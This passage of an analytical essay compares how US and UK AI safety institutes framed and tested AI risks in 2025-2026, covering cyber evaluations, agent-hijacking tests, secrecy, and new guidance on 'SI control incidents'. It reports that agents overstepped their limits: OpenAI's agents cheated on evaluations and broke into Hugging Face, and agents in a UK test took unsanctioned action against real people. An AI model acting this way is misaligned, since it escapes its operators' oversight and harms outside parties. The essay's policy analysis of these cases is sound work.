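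Trump's own remarks changed much less. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had named "loss of control" among the reasons for slowing the development of new models. The president blamed such concerns on "negative forces" and has repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. CNA's *Trump renames AI "super intelligence," rejects international oversight* (2026) reported that he rejected international control of AI as a "globalist scheme" at the United Nations a week before the accord.

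He was more willing to deal with China directly. On 25 September, after his summit with Xi Jinping, the US government announced a US-China channel for AI incidents and talks it called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Beijing's statement the next day called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". A channel for incidents would be useful whatever either government thought about a permanent loss of control, so agreeing to one is weak evidence of their views on the strong sense.

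On 4 October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and gave it 120 days to recommend what the federal government should do. Its remit includes cybersecurity, biosecurity and standards, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. The force will also review how agencies learn of AI-related breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and "other system failures", according to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026). An escaped agent would fall under "other system failures", as a malfunction to report.

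In a September interview, Clayton called AI a "national security issue" and argued against a pause because other countries would carry on (WBOI, *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*, 2026). After his appointment, he said that not being first would increase the risks, particularly from adversaries. He may be right about adversaries, but the Hugging Face agents belonged to an American company that was already among the leaders, and its position did not help it control them.

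### The British position

British ministers had less to change, because loss of control has been on their institute's agenda since 2023. Andy Burnham's principle that humans must always keep control of AI covers loss of control in both the strong and the weak sense. The closest American equivalent is a promise about unintended hacking, made by a president who dismisses the wider fear of losing control.

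Britain also has a public body that tests for the abilities involved in loss of control, whereas the American center's official page still lists only Lutnick's three examples. The two countries differ less in law than their language suggests. No British statute requires developers to let the institute test their models, and no American statute requires companies to stay in the accord.

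## What the two institutes tested, and what they could publish

Neither Lutnick's statement nor the British press release had legal force, so the wording mattered only as far as the institutes followed it. The press release left out loss of control, but staff at the British institute were publishing on it within a month. The American center has published evaluations only of Chinese models, and these contain a good deal on cyber-attacks and very little on biological or chemical weapons. It has also done many tests that are not public, and in 2026 some Trump administration officials tried to keep more of its work private.

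### What the American center has published

Since June 2025 the center has published at least five evaluations of AI models, all made by Chinese companies. In the first two, on early DeepSeek models and Kimi K2 Thinking, it measured how often the models repeated Communist Party narratives, among other things. The next three, on DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, came out between May and July 2026. Judging by NIST's summaries, only the GLM-5.2 evaluation included a test for biological misuse, and none included a chemical weapons test.

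CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model that the Beijing company Z.ai had released for anyone to download. CAISI measured the model's ability to carry out cyber-attacks. One benchmark uses 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser, and the model has to turn each flaw into the most powerful attack it can. GLM-5.2 earned about 21% of the available points, compared with 57% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which CAISI tested with some safeguards off.

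For biology, CAISI tested only the model's safeguards. Staff asked several models a private set of sensitive questions and recorded how often each one answered and in how much detail. GLM-5.2 answered more often than the American models and less often than the other Chinese ones. But the test "assesses compliance and detail, not accuracy", so a detailed wrong answer counts the same as a detailed right one, even though bad advice seems to have been one of the main things that held novices back in the Boston laboratory trial. The result is useful evidence about Z.ai's safeguards, which anyone who runs the model on their own computers can remove, but it doesn't show that GLM-5.2 would help anyone make a weapon.

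NIST (2026) released that assessment on 17 July. Six days later, UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which covered only hacking. The testers had the model attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts, while the best American models reached step 28.5 on average. A real company would be harder to break into, because the simulated network had no defenders and setting off alarms carried no penalty.

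The center's other publications are mostly about how to measure AI. In March, NIST (2026) issued the center's review of methods for monitoring AI systems after release, based on three workshops and a literature review. NIST also lists a paper on the statistics of model evaluations and an agreement to support testing when federal agencies buy AI, but none of these is about a particular weapon.

According to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*, NIST reorganised its consortium of outside companies and researchers in May 2026 into six task groups, including one on chemical and biological security and one on bias. The existence of a group is weak evidence of any work, because NIST had published no records of the consortium's meetings or achievements since it began in 2024.

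ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members* reports that the bias group will work with the research arm of the US intelligence agencies on misinformation, leaks of sensitive information and flawed reasoning. The aim is to let intelligence analysts use language models. An analyst needs to know whether a model's summary is reliable, which has little to do with whether the model treats job applicants fairly, so the group is also not what critics of the 2025 cuts had wanted. Still, "misinformation" was back in a NIST programme less than a year after the White House told the agency to remove the word from its risk framework.

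### Agents that nobody instructed

Until the autumn of 2026, CAISI's published tests of AI agents dealt mainly with hijacking by planted instructions. GLM-5.2 resisted every publicly known attack of this type that CAISI tried. Hijacking fits with Lutnick's three examples because a human attacker causes the harm. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a post on the center's research blog that NIST features on the center's page, comes closer to misaligned behaviour. Cheating on a test led OpenAI's agents to Hugging Face.

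On 16 October 2026 the center and two security agencies published guidance on the subject. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test advanced agents. CISA is the federal agency that protects civilian computer networks. The guidance introduces the term "SI control incident" (SI stands for super intelligence) for cases in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break the limits its operator had set on the task or on human oversight. The definition excludes hijacking, in which an attacker directs the agent's actions.

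This is loss of control in the weak sense under a new name, and it is close to the "system autonomy" that the Commerce Department dropped in 2025. The guidance advises companies to monitor agents for unexpected activity, stop it, and check that containment works before restarting. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that members of another consortium group, which covers agent capabilities, monitoring and containment, commented on the document. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST may add a section on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions to its main guide for handling computer incidents.

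The guidance gives companies ten practices for handling an incident, which suggests that officials consider the risk real. But the center has not published a test of whether a given model is likely to cause one.

| Risk | Published evaluations, out of five | Other public work |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber-attack | At least three | Guidance on the security of AI systems |
| Biological weapons | One, on safeguards only | A consortium group, shared with chemistry |
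| Chemical weapons | None | The same consortium group; Scale AI's DualChem questions |
| Attackers hijacking agents | At least two | None specific to it |
| Agents acting without instructions | None | The October 2026 practices; a consortium group; the post on cheating |
| Communist Party narratives | Two | None |
| Bias | None | A consortium group, for intelligence analysis |

Lutnick's list therefore describes the center's publications poorly. Cyber-attacks come first in both, but his other two examples barely appear in the publications. Competition with China better explains what the center published. Its staff were still following instructions, since Lutnick's statement had also told the center to compare American and foreign systems. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) gave the center five areas of focus: adoption of AI at home, adoption of American AI abroad, competition with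 China, secure deployment, and protection from adversaries. None of the five mentions biological or chemical weapons.

### More than 40 evaluations

The public record probably covers only a small and unrepresentative part of the work. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release, and said it had completed more than 40 such evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. Developers often gave the testers versions with reduced safeguards or none, and specialists from other agencies could take part. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes the company's side of the arrangement, including joint research on testing methods and a parallel partnership with the British government.

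The five published evaluations may not be among the 40. CAISI gave that figure while describing its agreements with developers, and it didn't need an agreement to test GLM-5.2, which it downloaded and ran on its own servers. American models appear in the published reports only for comparison. Biology and chemistry may therefore take up much more of the center's time than the table suggests. Officials chose chemistry as the first subject for the Scale partnership. According to FedScoop, the partnership dates from February 2025, four months before Lutnick's statement, so his list can't have been the reason for it.

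The agreements also allow for tests in classified settings, whereas the center's official remit mentions only unclassified ones. The difference became important within weeks.

### Who controls American testing

Most of what is known about the dispute comes from unnamed people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal for *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, which Hindustan Times republished. In April 2026, a few days after a former Anthropic researcher began running CAISI, the White House abruptly asked him to resign. Some officials blamed the administration's feud with Anthropic. Chris Fall was the director by May, when CAISI announced the three agreements. White House officials then told the center to take the announcement down while they finished an executive order on AI, though a press-release service still has a copy.

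President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. It tells the Treasury secretary and the heads of the NSA and CISA to "develop and maintain a classified benchmarking process" for the cyber abilities of advanced models, according to a letter the Republican senator Ted Budd sent to the White House that month (Budd, 2026). Those agencies decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", and the NSA director decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. The scheme is voluntary. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the government asks participating developers for access to a covered model for up to 30 days before "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, receive it.

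CAISI was not among the agencies Budd listed. The White House also left it out of the section on AI threats in a national security memorandum published the same week as the order. Biden's 2024 memorandum had made the institute the government's main point of contact for AI developers.

On 9 June the Journal reported that officials, including the national cyber director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing model assessments while the government put the order into effect. CAISI kept testing models internally. OpenAI argued for preserving CAISI's power, and some administration officials complained that Cairncross was giving a new group work that CAISI already did. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, worried that overzealous testing by any agency would slow companies down. In this account, they disagreed about who should test models and how strictly, but nobody seems to have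 proposed a different list of risks.

The GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 assessments came out in the second half of July, so the halt was either short or partial. Officials may have lifted it or exempted Chinese models. In his letter of 26 June, Budd had praised CAISI's public work on Chinese models and asked the White House to let the center publish its research "to the extent possible". Head Topics reported that the center halted public research again in the autumn. If so, the second halt did not cover the October guidance or DualChem.

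The administration was no more open about its own plans. It finished a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August but had not released it by 10 September, CBS News (2026) reported. Outsiders could not tell which risks the framework covered or what a company had to do to comply.

The center's latest name, CAISSI, follows from Trump's order in late September that federal agencies write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". As TechRadar pointed out, the order for now defines the new term as the same technologies as the old one, so the center's field did not change. In late November 2026 the center's page still listed much the same tasks as Lutnick's statement, including security guidance, voluntary agreements with developers, comparisons with foreign systems, and opposition to "burdensome" foreign regulation.

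The phrase "demonstrable risks" remains, with its three examples, but it now describes less of what the government does. The NSA decides the classified standard for cybersecurity, and the center has helped write guidance on control incidents, which are not among the three examples.

### What the British institute did next

Britain's wording of February 2025 is easier to compare with its institute's work, because the institute published its plans. On 5 March, 19 days after the renaming, the UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* offered researchers £5 million in grants of up to £200,000 each for work on misuse, the protection of critical systems such as energy grids, and ways for people to monitor AI systems and intervene when those systems operate autonomously. Ian Hogarth, who had stressed security in February, now described alignment and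 human oversight as two of the main open questions in "technical AI safety".

Less than a week later, the UK AI Security Institute set out its approach to "misuse and loss of control", a phrase absent from the press release. In May it published a research agenda covering six fields, including autonomous systems. In July it launched the Alignment Project, an international fund of about £15 million for research on making AI systems behave as people intend. By the end of 2025, according to its review of the year, it had also agreed to do joint research with Google DeepMind, including on how to monitor the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers.

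The press release therefore proved incomplete within weeks, because it had left out loss of control. It was more reliable about what the institute would not study. It explicitly ruled out bias, and neither the Challenge Fund nor the research agenda has a strand on it. AISI now describes its evaluations as covering cyber, chemical and biological misuse, autonomous capabilities and safeguards. The promised work on criminal misuse became another of the six fields, although the institute appears to have published far fewer results on it than on hacking or biology.

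The change of prime minister in 2026 seems to have altered the UK AI Security Institute's position in government more than its research. Burnham put more public emphasis on human control, but there is no other sign that the move to the Cabinet Office changed the list of risks. In the second half of the year the institute disclosed an incident of its own, in which agents in a routine hacking test took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". This was a small case of loss of control, a risk that critics had expected the institute to neglect.

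### Who gets to see the evidence

Calling a risk demonstrable doesn't specify who needs to see the evidence. A tester who finds that a chatbot gives out a recipe for anthrax can get the fault fixed by telling the developer privately, and a minister deciding where to spend money can read a classified file. But Lutnick's department used the word in a public statement to explain what a public body should work on, and voters and legislators can't judge that explanation without seeing some of the evidence.

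There are good reasons to keep some of the testing secret. The prompts that got the recipe would help a poisoner, and a working attack on a web browser is dangerous until users install the fix. If the NSA published its exact threshold for dangerous cyber abilities, a developer could train a model to score just below it. Public test questions lose their value once companies train on them. Developers might stop handing over unreleased models with the safeguards removed if every embarrassing result became news, and neither institute can force them to cooperate.

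Most of these are reasons to withhold the details of a test, not its results. CAISI kept its biology questions private and still published how often each model answered them. The UK AI Security Institute did much the same on a larger scale in December 2025, when it released its first public analysis of the trends it had seen in two years of testing. It is harder to protect developers' goodwill this way, because a company may object to the score itself.

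Outsiders could not check Kyle's claim in Munich about PhD-level models until the institute published its figures ten months later. The figures supported his claim more strongly for biology than for chemistry, and the institute released them without publishing any dangerous questions.

Secret evidence about weapons has misled governments before. In February 2003 the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, told the United Nations that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. The claim came largely from one informant's account, which outsiders could not examine and which the informant later admitted making up. AI tests are easier to check because they can be repeated, but outsiders must be allowed to repeat them, and the NSA keeps its cyber tests secret.

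As a compromise, the Federation of American Scientists has proposed that the Defense Department appoint outside assessors from research centers that already hold security clearances, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, while the agencies keep the final decision. Sponsors restrict the outside work these centers can do, so the assessors would not depend on money from AI companies. They could catch technical mistakes without publishing anything that would help an attacker. I think this would be a real improvement, but the assessors would still depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, and the public would still have to trust their conclusions.

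Secrecy also affects some risks much more than others. Anyone can test a chatbot for bias by giving it identical CVs under different names. The agents' break-in at Hugging Face left records that outside investigators could read and report on, and the October guidance advises companies to publicly share information about such incidents. For biological and chemical weapons, the most important evidence may well be in files that the public will never see. A requirement to demonstrate a risk in public would therefore favour bias, and loss of control in the weak sense, over biological and chemical weapons, which are two of the three risks on the American list.
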